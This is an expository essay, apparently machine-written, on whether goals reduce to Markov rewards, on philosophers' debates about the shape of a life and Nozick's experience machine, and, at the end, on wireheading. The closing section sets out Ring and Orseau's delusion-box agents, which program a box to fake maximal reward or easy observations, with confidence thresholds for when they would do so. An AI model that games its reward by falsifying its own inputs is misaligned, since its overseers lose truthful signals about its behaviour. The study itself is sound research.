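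Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add a stronger axiom, *path-obliviousness*, for cases where only the first and last states matter. The value of a history is then φ(last state) − φ(first state), where the potential φ assigns one number to each state. They suggest chess and tennis as examples, unlike gymnastics and diving, where judges score the whole performance. Describing memoryless preferences takes two numbers for each possible step, additive preferences take one for each step, and path-oblivious preferences take one for each state.

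They also show that an agent with memoryless preferences has a best policy that depends only on the current state, provided that state determines the odds of what comes next and every policy has a well-defined value. So if acting well requires remembering something the state leaves out, no Markov reward expresses the goal.

### Tasks that defeat every Markov reward

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learning agent, Bob, through rewards alone. They consider three kinds of task:

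- A set of acceptable policies. Every acceptable policy must earn more than every other policy, and in the strict version the acceptable ones must also tie.
- A partial ordering of policies, from great to terrible.
- A partial ordering of histories of a fixed length, such as "Safely reach the goal in less than thirty steps", or failing that a halfway point in under twenty.

For each kind they prove that some environment and task exist for which no Markov reward works. One example with two states and two actions is enough for all three. Suppose a traveller alternates between two villages, and in each she always orders the same dish, either fish or soup. She wants fish in one village and soup in the other, and doesn't mind which way round. Let *f*₁ and *s*₁ be the rewards for fish and soup in the first village, and *f*₂ and *s*₂ those in the second. One round of visits then earns

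- fish, then soup: *f*₁ + *s*₂
- soup, then fish: *s*₁ + *f*₂
- fish in both: *f*₁ + *f*₂
- soup in both: *s*₁ + *s*₂.

The two acceptable plans together earn *f*₁ + *f*₂ + *s*₁ + *s*₂, and so do the two unacceptable ones. Because these totals are equal, the acceptable plans cannot each earn more than both unacceptable ones. Discounting doesn't change this, since it only rescales the numbers for the second village. Abel and colleagues add that changing how the agent moves between the states doesn't help either. If two policies are both optimal, then a policy that takes its action for one state from the first and its action for the other state from the second is also optimal.

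Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to their fifth axiom. The traveller prefers soup in the second village if she had fish in the first, and fish if she had soup. A nonnegative multiplier can shrink the difference between two futures but cannot reverse their order.

The problem also arises when an agent on a grid has the task of always moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the state is only the agent's position, no Markov reward ranks the four acceptable policies above all the others. Abel and colleagues also give a different type of counterexample, in which Alice accepts one policy and rejects another that differs from it only in a state the agent never reaches. No reward can separate the two, but this is a weak objection to rewards, since both policies produce the same history.

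Some finite environments contain no inexpressible tasks. In an environment with a single state, for example, we can reward any set of actions we like. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) therefore restates the 2021 theorem too strongly, as if every finite environment contained an inexpressible task. Such tasks are still common in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tried, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly all settings some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

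### Finding a reward when there is one

For all three kinds of task, Abel and colleagues give algorithms that find a suitable reward or show that none exists. For a task about policies, the algorithm first computes how often each policy is expected to take each action in each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's value is the sum of these visit counts, each multiplied by the corresponding reward, so requiring one policy to beat another gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. The algorithm then uses linear programming, a standard method for solving many such inequalities at once, to look for rewards that satisfy all of them by the widest margin. If the widest margin is zero, no reward can express the task.

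Given a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm only has to compare them with their neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. This is enough because we can turn any policy into an optimal one by improving it one state at a time. Starting from an unacceptable policy, this process has to reach a neighbour before it reaches an acceptable policy. A reward that ranks the neighbours below the acceptable policies therefore ranks the policies that come earlier in the process even lower.

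These algorithms are guaranteed to run in polynomial time only when any number can be used as a reward. A version of the problem that allows only finitely many reward values is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known. Alice must also know which environment Bob will act in. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward expresses it in all of them.

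### Several objectives and aversion to risk

People often want several things at once, such as a taxi that is safe, punctual and cheap to run. Suppose each aim has its own reward function, and some rule ranks policies by their expected totals on all of them. Skalse and Abate prove that if any single Markov reward reproduces the ranking, then a fixed weighted sum of the separate rewards does too. Except in degenerate cases, a single Markov reward therefore cannot express a rule that gives safety absolute priority, ranks policies by their worst score or by how many targets they meet, or maximizes one score subject to a minimum on another. The result resembles John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem that, under certain conditions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

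Keeping the scores separate avoids the limit. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that for any set of deterministic policies, there is a multidimensional Markov reward that characterizes it. In the village example, we could count fish dinners and soup dinners separately and accept only plans that yield at least one of each per round.

Risk aversion causes a similar problem. Suppose an agent's path utility is the square root of all the money she earns, and she must choose between £5 for certain and an even chance of £11 or nothing. If she has earned nothing so far, the safe option is worth about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66, so she takes the £5. If she has already earned £100, the safe option is worth about 10.25 and the gamble about 10.27, so she gambles. Her choice depends on her past earnings, and if the state doesn't record them, no Markov reward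 can reproduce her choices.

Skalse and Abate prove a general version for discount factors of at least 0.5. If two Markov rewards rank all sequences of states and actions in the same order, the totals they produce differ only in zero point and scale. So a designer cannot make an agent cautious by finding a second reward whose total is the square root or logarithm of the first reward's total.

Skalse and Abate's proof covers every sequence of states and actions, including those that a particular environment makes impossible. They point out that the result can fail if only the possible ones count. In a tree-shaped environment, where only one route leads to each state, a reward can reproduce any transformation of the total. They set this case aside because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward would not carry over to another one.

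### Adding the past to the state

Any environment becomes tree-shaped if the description of each state includes how the agent got there. This is the main reply to the impossibility results, and it works for every path utility on finite histories. We make the state the entire history so far, pay nothing until the last step, and then pay the path utility of the completed history. The sum of the rewards equals the path utility, and the reward depends only on the current state and action. (If the agent discounts, we scale up the final payment to compensate.)

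We can also spread the reward over the trajectory by giving each step the change in path utility that it brings. When we add up these changes, each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so only the final value remains. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) writes any reward for a whole trajectory as such a sum, assuming that the representation of each state identifies everything that came before it.

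State augmentation therefore lets rewards at each step express any path utility over finite histories, but it does not help with preferences that no path utility fits. Suppose a taxi firm wants the highest expected profit from plans whose expected safety score is at least zero. Plan A has a profit of 1 and a safety score of 0, plan B has 10 and −1, and plan C has 0 and 1. The firm prefers A to B because B is not safe enough. But an even gamble between B and C has an expected profit of 5 and meets the safety condition, while one between A and C has an expected profit of only 0.5. The firm now prefers the gamble containing B, which violates the independence axiom. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained objectives can break this axiom. Giving the taxi more memory does not help, because the firm has no utility function over histories to turn into rewards. *Three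 Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a similar point about the completeness axiom, arguing that if the reward hypothesis holds, no goal can involve outcomes that the agent cannot compare.

The restriction to finite histories also matters. A traveller may want to keep returning to the coast forever, but no finite history shows whether she has succeeded, so there is no last step at which to reward her. Bowling and colleagues handle endless interaction by comparing policies over increasingly long finite stretches. They count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some length onwards, the agent always weakly prefers the histories the first policy produces.

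Putting the whole history into the state makes learning harder in practice. Suppose the traveller who likes variety stays for fourteen days instead of three. With four possibilities a day, there are 4¹³ possible pasts by the last morning, which combine with that day's weather to make more than 134 million states. She never meets the same state twice on one trip, and unless she can generalize from similar histories, she can't apply what she learns from one past to another. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning.

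A single reward at the end is also hard to learn from, because it doesn't show which of the fourteen days led to it. Rewarding changes along the way helps, and the total stays the same whatever values the designer assigns to unfinished histories. Andrew Ng and colleagues studied this method in 1999 under the name reward shaping. Abel and Ho show how it can go wrong with the example of a runner training for a marathon. If she rewards herself whenever she beats yesterday's time but never penalizes herself for slowing down, her best strategy is to alternate between slowing down and speeding up. If the reward is instead a difference of potentials, the penalty for slowing down cancels the reward for speeding up again.

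### Reward machines

In practice, an agent rarely needs its whole past. The cautious earner needs only a running total of what she has received. The reward at each step can then be the square root of the new total minus the square root of the old one. Ávila Pires and colleagues develop this approach, called stock augmentation, in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025). They tested it with a learning agent in small grid worlds and the video game Pong.

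The traveller who likes variety has to remember even less, only whether she has walked yet and whether she has been to the museum. A *reward machine*, which Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, stores this kind of memory. It has a finite set of memory states, including a starting state. A labelling function turns each step in the environment into a symbol, such as "sunny walk". For each memory state and symbol, the machine specifies the next memory state and the reward. The table gives a complete machine for the traveller, including her bonus of 6 for doing both activities.

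| Memory | Sunny walk | Rainy walk | Museum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 8, then "walked" | 2, then "walked" | 5, then "museum" |
| Walked | 8 | 2 | 11, then "both" |
| Museum | 14, then "both" | 8, then "both" | 5 |
| Both | 8 | 2 | 5 |

A sunny walk, a museum visit and another sunny walk earn 8 + 11 + 8 = 27, which is the sum of the days plus the bonus. The policy now depends on both the environment state and the memory state, as *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. Two kinds of weather and four memory states make eight combinations. To plan a trip of fixed length she must also know which day it is, but that still makes at most 112 combinations over a fortnight.

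*RM-VLM* (2026) states the general principle that rewards that are not Markov over the environment's states become Markov over these pairs. A reward machine can also handle the two villages by recording which dish the traveller ate last. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* proves that in at least one environment, a reward machine can produce an ordering of policies that no Markov reward can.

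Reward machines have limits of their own. A finite memory cannot count without bound, so it cannot check that an agent has returned exactly as many objects as it borrowed if there is no maximum. Pushdown reward machines add a stack, a form of memory that can keep growing. An ordinary machine also pays fixed amounts. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) gives the example of a miner whose pay varies with the purity of the ore and the market price, and lets the machine pay random amounts instead. (If only the expected total matters, a machine that paid the average price would rank policies correctly, but a learner who sees only the noisy payments still has to work out what the machine is.)

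A compact memory does not guarantee easy learning either. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) distinguishes tasks where the reward arrives at the steps that advance the machine's memory from tasks where it does not. The traveller receives her bonus as soon as she has done both activities. If she received it only on the journey home, the ranking of trips would be the same, but she would have less to guide her.

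### What belongs in the description of a state

The traveller's path utility is holistic or additive depending on what the states record, so the claim that a goal reduces to a reward at each step is incomplete until we say what the states contain. If they can contain the whole history, the claim is true of every path utility on finite histories, and we learn nothing about the goal from it. If we fix the states in advance, we can test the claim by checking whether the agent's ranking of futures depends on past events that the states don't record.

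There is often no natural line between the present state and its history, because present facts carry traces of the past. A bank balance is a fact about today, but it may hold all the history the cautious earner needs. A soaked coat shows that its owner has walked in the rain. The line can also differ between observers. Bowling and colleagues allow for a designer who sees more than the agent does. A reward can then depend only on the latest step in the designer's record and still look history-dependent to the agent. How much of the past to record is therefore a practical decision about memory and learning, but if the record is part of the world, it also matters whether the agent can falsify it.

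## Whether a life is worth more or less than its moments

Someone who designs rewards can make any path utility over finite histories additive by choosing what the states record. We have less freedom with a human life, because we already have ideas about how well a person is doing at a given time and about how good her life is as a whole. Philosophers call both of these *well-being*. If a good life is just a life with enough well-being in its moments, we can find the well-being of the whole life by adding up the well-being of its moments. The philosopher David Velleman denies in *Well-Being and Time* that the whole is such a sum.

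### A life that improves and a life that declines

Velleman describes two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth and ends with success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other goes from a blissful childhood and early triumphs to disasters in midlife and misery in old age. We can pair each moment of one life with an equally good moment of the other, so the totals are the same. Velleman thinks most people would still call the first life better. Dorsey (2015) uses the name *shape of a life hypothesis* for the general idea that lives are better when momentary well-being slopes upwards.

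The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. How well off someone is at a moment depends only on her circumstances at that moment.
2. Two lives can contain the same amounts of momentary well-being in a different order.
3. One of these lives can still be better than the other.
4. So the sum of a life's momentary well-being does not determine how good the life is.

Someone who thinks a life is worth the sum of its moments may suspect that readers forget the two lives are supposed to have equal totals. Perhaps readers assume that the joys and miseries of adulthood are deeper than those of childhood, which would make the totals unequal. Velleman replies that people who prefer the improving life would not give this as their reason, but would say that getting better is better than getting worse. This reply has limited force, because people are sometimes wrong about why they prefer something.

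The example is also consistent with a weighted sum. Michael Slote, whose essay *Goods and Lives* Velleman builds on, compares a politician who reaches high office late in life with one who reaches it young and then loses it for good. Slote finds the first man more fortunate and suggests that what happens late in life counts for more. A sum that gives later years more weight is still additive in the sense used so far, which allows a different utility function for each period. The example alone therefore doesn't show that the value of a life is holistic.

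To test Slote's explanation, Velleman imagines a politician who knows only that his life will include ten years of success, which he can have in his thirties or his fifties. Velleman suspects the politician would be indifferent. He would start to care if he learned that the later success would complete a slow climb and the earlier one would come before a fall. On this view, timing matters only because when an event happens usually determines its place in a life story, and later events can change what earlier ones meant.

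Velleman's best argument that a life's value is not the sum of its moments' values does not depend on timing. Suppose a politician toils for years, then either wins an election or wins a lottery that lets him retire early, and is equally well off from then on in either case. The election victory rewards his efforts, but the lottery win makes them superfluous. If he prefers the victory for this reason, he should have no such preference after an idle youth, when there are no efforts to reward. The difference in value between the two outcomes then depends on what came before, so no sum of separate values for youth and middle age can reproduce his valuation.

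The example also rules out formulas more complex than a sum. Toil followed by victory and toil followed by winning the lottery contain the same amounts of well-being in the same order, so any formula that uses only those amounts and their order must give both the same value, even if it weights some moments more heavily or favors an upward trend. Velleman calls the value of a life "strongly irreducible" for this reason.

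Velleman makes a similar point about misfortune. If only the total counted, a lesson from a book would make up for a personal tragedy just as well as an equally valuable lesson learned from the tragedy itself. People seem to think that learning from the tragedy redeems it in a way that reading the book does not. Likewise, ten bad years of marriage may lead to happiness with the same partner or to divorce and happiness with someone else. Even if the two lives are equally good day by day, Velleman prefers the first. He doubts that fulfilled desires explain this. Suppose that throughout the bad years you wanted to save the marriage and worked at it, but wanted just as strongly to start afresh with someone else and did nothing about it. Each ending then fulfils one old desire and frustrates the other, yet he still prefers the ending in which your efforts pay off.

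Another of his arguments is less convincing. He says that if well-being added up, a happy childhood would permanently raise the lowest value a life could have, but readers of a biography do not think of its subject as "fifteen years to the good". Suppose, though, that a life lasts 75 years and each year is worth between −10 and 10. Fifteen perfect years raise the lowest possible total from −750 to −450, so the life could still be terrible. A reader who adds up the years can therefore agree that a happy childhood settles very little about how good the whole life will be.

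The two views differ on when it is rational to prolong one's life. If a life's value is the sum of its moments, more life is worth having whenever the extra days would be good on balance. Velleman thinks a person can rationally turn down a few more good weeks, or hold on through continued adversity, if this gives her life a better ending.

### Organic unities and comprehensive outcomes

The idea that a whole can differ in value from the sum of its parts is older than this debate. G. E. Moore, in *Principia Ethica* (1903), called such wholes *organic unities*. His example was the awareness of a beautiful object. He thought the object has little value if nobody is aware of it, and awareness alone has little value too, but awareness of beauty is among the best things there are. In Moore's view, the parts keep their own value inside the whole. Velleman similarly holds that a redeemed misfortune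 was just as bad while it lasted, and that only its contribution to the life changes.

Moore's example involves things that happen at the same time, so one can accept organic unities and still add up value over time. A moment of looking at a painting could be worth more than the sum of its parts, even if an afternoon in the gallery is worth just the sum of its moments.

Amartya Sen drew a different distinction, between a *culmination outcome*, which is the result alone, and a *comprehensive outcome*, which includes how the result came about. In his example, a guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host led her to the most comfortable chair, but she would not rush to take it herself. Her preference shows that the process can matter, since she ends up in the same chair either way, but it does not make her path utility holistic. A sum can represent her preference by giving a low value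 to the step in which she grabs the chair. Velleman's politician is different because the value of his victory depends on a separate period of his life.

### Giving the pattern a date

A pattern such as improvement seems to threaten the separability of times, which a sum requires. Defenders of sums can try to answer this by assigning the pattern's value to particular times, as John Broome does in *Weighing Lives* (2004). He takes a person's well-being at a time to include everything that is good or bad for her at that time. We could say, for example, that the politician is better off on the day of his victory because, unlike a lottery winner, he is enjoying a success he has earned, so the value of his life can still be a sum.

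This is state augmentation applied to well-being, since "earned" refers to a fact about the past. The same method works for a misfortune that someone learns from. The benefit comes when she learns the lesson, so the bad years don't have to become better retroactively.

(Broome himself rejects the separability of times for the world as a whole. If we rank each time without looking at the others, we can't count it as better for one person to live a long life than for two people to live short ones in succession.)

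Velleman objects that we think of a person's current well-being as a matter of her present circumstances. He adds that we do not say of someone who dies while still hard at work that she fared worse and worse towards the end because more and more of her ambitions would go unfulfilled. These points count against goods that depend on the future, but they have less force against goods that depend on the past, because having earned one's office seems as much a present circumstance as being a widow.

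Velleman also objects that we can always make the values of moments add up by defining them to fit. A second egg roll is worth less to you than the first, but their *marginal* values, meaning what each adds to your total, must sum to that total. If we work out a moment's well-being from what it adds to the life, the sum is correct by definition and doesn't show how the person was faring. Velleman thinks we judge well-being at a moment by considering only that moment, much as we judge someone's finances without asking about her health, so the values we assign to separate moments need not add up to the value of the life.

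The disagreement is therefore about whether the election winner is better off, day by day, than the lottery winner. Velleman assumes in his example that the election winner is not, but someone who thinks earned success makes daily life better than unearned success does will reject that assumption.

A simpler reply is that the shape of a life matters only through its effects. A person whose life is improving has hope, and later enjoys looking back at how far she has come, while a person in decline feels dread and regret. If these feelings are part of how good each moment is, the improving life normally has the higher total. Velleman's example rules this out by making the totals equal, but our intuitions come from real lives, in which hope usually accompanies improvement. This reply explains the preference for improvement fairly well. It explains the marriages less well, because the earlier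 failure still seems to count even if you are equally content every day in both cases.

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin state conditions under which experience adds up over time. They are concerned with the total utility of an episode, given how good or bad it feels at each instant, and their conditions are roughly these:

- Putting a neutral stretch before or after an episode does not change its total utility.
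- Making the experience better at some instants never lowers the total.
- Replacing one part of an episode with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole.

They prove that the conditions hold exactly when we can rank episodes by adding up some function of the feeling at each instant, with neutral feelings counting as zero. The first condition implies that an hour of pleasure is worth the same early or late in an otherwise neutral day. The last implies that the ranking of two ways a person's middle age could go cannot depend on the childhood that came before, a claim Velleman denies. But the conditions are about experience, so a person can accept them for pleasure and still think that a rewarded effort is better for her than an unrewarded one that feels the same.

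### More pain with a better end

The second condition is closely related to *temporal monotonicity*, the rule that adding painful moments to an episode makes it worse and adding pleasant ones makes it better. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) say this rule has the force of a logical principle, but people's judgments often violate it.

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues had 32 male students hold a hand in cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds, with the water at 14 °C. The long trial, with the other hand, began the same way but continued for another 30 seconds, while the experimenter secretly warmed the water by about one degree. The water was still unpleasant, but less so for most students. The students had not been told that the trials would differ in anything but the hand used, and the order of the trials and the choice of hand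 varied between students. They expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat.

Twenty-two of the 32 students chose the long trial. On a scale from 0 to 14, the students' average discomfort after 60 seconds was almost the same in both trials, at 8.44 in the short one and 8.34 in the long one. In the last 30 seconds of the long trial, it fell by 2.65 points. Among the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the long trial. Six of the other 11 chose the short one. In a second experiment, without the continuous ratings, 24 of 37 chose the long trial.

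Averaging the worst moment and the last moment predicts these choices. If we take the reading at 60 seconds as the worst, the short trial scores 8.44 and the long trial about 7. An earlier experiment by Carol Varey and Kahneman found the same pattern in judgments about other people. Participants saw discomfort ratings that a stranger had supposedly given every five minutes, and they judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8. The longer series has a higher total (19 versus 15) but a lower average of the worst and last ratings (6 versus 8). The length of a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, made no significant difference to how patients judged it afterwards, although it ranged from 4 to 69 minutes.

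These results give some support to Velleman's side, since people evaluate an episode as a whole rather than by adding up its moments. But Kahneman and colleagues call the choice of the long trial a mistake. They don't believe that anyone who had just spent 60 seconds in the water would turn down a dry towel in favour of 30 more seconds of slightly warmer water. One student was heard to mutter, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." Most of the students said, wrongly, that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall. They didn't say that they were accepting extra pain for the sake of a better memory. On average they knew that the long trial had lasted longer, but they made little use of this.

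Someone who thinks a life is worth the sum of its moments can argue that preferring an improving life is the same mistake on a larger scale. The improving life ends better, and perhaps we respond only to that. Readers of Velleman's example could make this mistake even though they aren't relying on memory, because Varey and Kahneman's participants made it with every number in front of them.

However, the mistake in the cold-water experiment was choosing extra pain. Velleman's two lives are equally long and contain the same good and bad moments, so someone who prefers the improving one is not choosing extra misery. She can care about order and still choose the shorter cold-water trial. A preference for good endings does not explain the lottery case either, since both versions end equally well. The experiment therefore weakens the evidence from rising and falling lives more than the evidence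 from rewarded effort.

The paper discusses whether a doctor should be allowed to add a period of milder pain to a procedure so that patients remember it less badly. Patients would probably refuse if they only heard the plan described, but most would choose the longer version again after going through both. The paper leaves open which preference should count, so it is not quite settled that choosing the longer version is an error.

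### The experience machine

The cold-water results concern how feelings combine over time. Robert Nozick's *experience machine* is the standard test of a different question, whether feelings are all that matters. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank. You would choose your experiences in advance, but once inside you would forget that they came from a machine. Nozick asked whether you should plug in for life.

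Nozick's target was *hedonism*, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. If hedonism is true, a life in the experience machine would be better for you than your real life if it held more pleasure. But most people judge that it would not be better, even when they set aside their duties to others and the risk that the machine will break down. The conclusion is that contact with reality is good for us in itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* presents this step as an inference to the best explanation. A stricter proof would fail, because a thing can matter to most people without being good in itself, as wealth may.

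The strength of the argument depends on its explanation, and Felipe De Brigard offered a different one in 2010. He suggested that people want to keep whatever life they have. Psychologists call an irrational preference for the way things are *status quo bias*. De Brigard told students that they were already living in a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54 per cent of those told nothing about their real life chose to leave. So did 50 per cent of those told they would wake up as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, but only 13 per cent of those told they would wake up in a maximum-security prison.

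If contact with reality mattered a great deal to nearly everyone, far more than half should have left the machine for Monaco. But each group had at most 24 students, so 13 per cent was three people. The prison result is weak evidence about status quo bias, because leaving for prison also means giving up a lot of pleasure. De Brigard's design also reverses the bias instead of removing it, since people who prefer what they are used to will now prefer to stay in the machine.

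Dan Weijers tried to remove it in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013). When he gave students Nozick's original scenario, 66 of 79 preferred reality. He then wrote a new scenario about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Participants had to say which would be best for Boris from now on. This time 54.5 per cent chose the machine. (Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, gives the number of participants as 82, but Weijers's notes give 77, and 42 out of 77 is exactly this percentage.)

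The share choosing the machine was about 40 percentage points higher than in Nozick's scenario, but status quo bias may account for only part of that. Weijers also tested intermediate versions and broke down the difference in a later talk, *There's No Place Like Home* (2019). Removing distractions from the story while keeping the choice personal added 16 points, making the choice for a stranger added 12, and splitting Boris's past evenly between the machine and reality added the last 12. Only this last change isolates the status quo, although choosing for a stranger may also loosen people's attachment to their own lives.

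Many participants also failed to accept the terms of Nozick's story. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Weijers found that 34 per cent of those who refused the machine rejected some part of the description, for example by worrying that it would malfunction. In the 1974 version, users come out every two years to choose their next experiences, and 9 per cent of those who refused objected, in effect, that this would be depressing, which is a hedonistic reason for refusing. A 2018 study by Guido Löhr found such failures of imagination in 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality and 39 per cent of the non-philosophers who did.

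### What survives of the argument

Boris's choice has its own flaw. Nearly all of his best experiences happened in the machine, and the story describes life there as far more enjoyable. Rowland points out that someone can value both pleasure and reality and still tell Boris to take the machine, because it offers so much more pleasure. De Brigard's results fit this view, since many more people chose to stay in the machine when the alternative was prison than when it was Monaco.

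Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Of 81 participants, 73 chose reality. Judging by their explanations, seven of the other eight had ticked the wrong box by accident or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers it a severe flaw that participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist would say. Rowland reasonably replies that people who saw no difference should have split about evenly between the two boxes, and that only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. Most explained that reality matters in itself.

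An objection that is harder to answer is that when both lives are equally pleasant, choosing the real one doesn't mean giving up any pleasure, so even someone who is almost sure that hedonism is true has a reason to choose it in case reality matters. Rowland's result is therefore good evidence that most people give reality some weight, but it doesn't show how much. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer also object that the real life may seem better in such comparisons because it does some good in the world, which would make it morally better but not better for the person who lives it.

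People are divided over whether to give up pleasure to stay in reality. In preliminary work that Weijers presented in a 2019 talk, 42 per cent of 140 American participants said they would enter a machine that offered them a more enjoyable life. He told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, and 68 per cent of this group said they would enter. Much of the attraction of reality may therefore be the real people in it. A preference for real people is still a problem for hedonism, because the machine would have supplied convincing copies of them in both versions. De Brigard remains unpersuaded that reality matters, and in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) he adds the example of people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

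The machine combines real pleasure with false beliefs, so it is not a pure test of the hedonic shortcut. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven ran a purer test in 2018 by replacing the machine with a pill that changes how people feel without changing what they perceive. The share of people who chose pleasure rose from 29 per cent with the machine to 53 per cent with the pill. Part of the rise may be because a pill is more familiar than a tank with electrodes. But the result suggests that many people who refuse the machine object more to being cut off from the world than to getting pleasure without earning it.

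### Caring about reality without caring about order

Nozick and Velleman both reject the idea that a good life is a sum of pleasures, but Nozick's argument is about which things are good, and Velleman's is about how goods at different times combine. A person can accept either argument without the other, so a refusal to enter Nozick's experience machine does not count as support for Velleman.

Suppose a decade in the machine brings 8 units of pleasure and a decade of ordinary life brings 5. Someone who adds 4 to the value of each decade she spends among real people and events values four decades of ordinary life at 36 and four in the machine at 32. She refuses the machine, even though her path utility is just the sum of the values of the decades.

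Someone else cares only about how her life feels, but she wants it to improve and adds a bonus of 6 if it does, which makes her path utility holistic. The machine suits her because in Nozick's 1989 version users can program the sequence of experiences for the rest of their lives. She can program decades worth 5, 7, 9 and 11, which total 38 with the bonus, while four equal decades of ordinary life total 20.

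Velleman's politician would have a reason to refuse the machine if he wanted his efforts to be actually rewarded, since the machine would give him only the impression of having struggled and won. He would not have this reason if he cared only about the feeling of a hard-won success, because the machine could give him the whole story in the right order.

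## Agents that prefer the signal to the world

The word "wireheading" goes back to an experiment that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954. When a rat pressed a bar, a current ran through a wire into the reward centre of its brain. Hibbard (2012) reports in *Model-based Utility Functions* that the rats neglected eating to keep the current coming. We can describe the current as a shortcut to pleasure, if it felt good, or as a misleading guide to the food the rats needed. The second description is the useful one for artificial agents, because they need not feel anything.

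### An agent that can set its own inputs

Formal work on this problem usually starts with AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter defined. At each step it sends an action to its environment and receives an observation and a reward. It considers every computer program that could have produced what it has received so far, gives a program *n* bits long the weight 2⁻ⁿ, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward under those weights.

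No computer could run AIXI, but the model shows what an agent would do if it were limited only by its information. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, pattern a more general agent on it. A utility function *u* gives a number, normally between 0 and 1, to every history *h* of actions and observations, and a weight *w* sets how much each step counts. The agent then works out values from two rules:

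value of *h* = *w* × *u*(*h*) + value of the best next action

value of action *a* after *h* = Σ ρ(*o* | *h*, *a*) × value of (*h*, *a*, *o*).

Here ρ(*o* | *h*, *a*) is the probability the agent gives to observing *o* next, and Σ runs over all possible observations. The agent adds up utilities over time, but the utility of each step can depend on everything that came before it, so the agent is not limited to Markov rewards. Its utilities are still restricted, because this kind of history contains only what the agent did and what came in through its inputs.

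Ring and Orseau then give the agent a *delusion box*, a device between the environment and the agent's inputs. Each action now has two parts, an ordinary action in the environment and a program for the box. The box runs the program on each observation from the environment and passes the result to the agent. At first it passes everything on unchanged. A traveller with such a box could reprogram her step counter and also alter what she sees and hears.

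### Four agents and one box

Ring and Orseau consider four agents that differ only in *u* and *w*. The first is a reinforcement-learning agent. Its utility at each step is the reward in its latest observation, and it weights every step equally up to a fixed horizon. This agent programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step.

How confident must it be that the box exists? Call this confidence *p*, and let *r̄* be the average reward it expects if there is a box and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least *p* per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most *p* × *r̄* + (1 − *p*) × 1, on the generous assumption that a world without a box would pay the full reward every time. The first number is larger when

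*p* > 1/(2 − *r̄*).

If honest work earns 0.5 per step, the agent will use the box once it is more than two thirds sure the box exists. If honest work earns 0.9, it may wait until it is about 91 per cent sure, because it has less to gain. These thresholds are upper limits, so the agent may start sooner.

The goal-seeking agent has no reward signal. It gets a utility of 1 the first time its observations pass some test, and each step of delay halves the value of that utility. Suppose the goal is to see the view from a summit, which takes ten steps to reach, while the box can display the same view after three. Climbing is worth 2⁻¹⁰ and using the box is worth at least *p* × 2⁻³, so the agent will use the box if *p* exceeds 2⁻⁷, or 1 in 128. Removing the reward signal therefore doesn't solve the problem if success is still defined by what the agent observes.

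The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next input. The real world keeps surprising it, so it has the box produce something easy to predict, such as an endless row of zeros. Ring and Orseau argue that the agent won't first learn enough about the world to stop needing the box. A predictor makes more mistakes before it settles on a hypothesis that it initially found less probable, and "there is a box of some kind" starts out more probable than any complete description of a world with a box in it. The agent therefore becomes convinced that the box exists while it still finds the rest of the world hard to predict.

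The knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, tries to rule out possible environments. Its utility is −ρ(*h*), where ρ(*h*) is the total prior probability of all the environments that fit its history, and it counts only the utility at a fixed distance in the future. If the environments that still fit by then have a total prior probability of 0.5, its utility is −0.5, and if they have a total of 0.01, its utility is −0.01. An agent that uses a box to write its own observations learns only that it has the box, so it has to observe the real environment to rule out more.

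Of the four, only the knowledge-seeking agent does what its designers intended, although the argument for it is narrower than for the others. The argument assumes that the agent already knows the true environment when it chooses actions, while the prior still determines its utility. The conclusion is only that this agent will not use the box consistently. Ring and Orseau expect an agent that has to learn about its environment to behave the same way eventually. Orseau (2011) partly supports this expectation in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* by proving that, for certain ways of weighting the future, a knowledge-seeking agent explores its world optimally in the long run.

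Curiosity, however, is a very specialized remedy for wireheading. Hibbard objects that people will want agents for many purposes. An agent that only wants to learn, for example, has no reason to keep the streets clean once it knows how dirty they are.

### What the results assume

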